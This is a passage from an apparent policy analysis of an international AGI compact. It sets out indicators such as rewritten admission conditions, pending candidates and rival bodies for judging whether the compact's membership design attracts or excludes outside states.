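| Rewritten conditions | Tests that changed after a candidate had passed or nearly passed | Better algorithms can make a stricter limit necessary |
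| Empty waiting rooms | Candidates, compared with the states that could apply | A project that admits states quickly also has few waiting |
| Rival bodies | New projects that train frontier models or help others to do so | States may join a rival and still keep the Compact's limits |

The first three are signs that the design is drawing outsiders in, and abandoned projects are the strongest of these. If a country with 300,000 advanced chips cancels a frontier training run and opens its data centres to inspectors, it has given up something its leaders and companies wanted. Sixty signatures from countries without such chips would be much weaker evidence. To judge whether the Compact caused the change, an observer could compare that country with similar ones that received no offer.

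The other three are signs that the design is shutting outsiders out. A long list of candidates can also be a bad sign if none of them is admitted. The CPTPP's members have left applications from China and Taiwan pending for more than five years, so the number of candidates should always be reported with how long they have waited. The count of rival bodies needs a baseline, because WAICO and EFAI existed before any joint AGI project did. It would be more worrying if countries that had applied to the Compact withdrew and joined a rival instead.

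An observer can often tell a necessary change of conditions from an excuse by checking whether it applies to existing members. If the core lowers the limit on outside training because algorithms have improved, every associate should have to meet the new limit from the same day as candidates. If only candidates have to meet it, the core is probably trying to keep them out.

The signs may also differ between countries. Kenya could receive cheap models and a regular income while China, offered terms it would never accept, builds a competing system. Combined figures would hide the more dangerous result, so the inspectorate should publish separate figures for each country every six months. At the rate of AI progress METR has measured, a review every five years would come too late to change anything.
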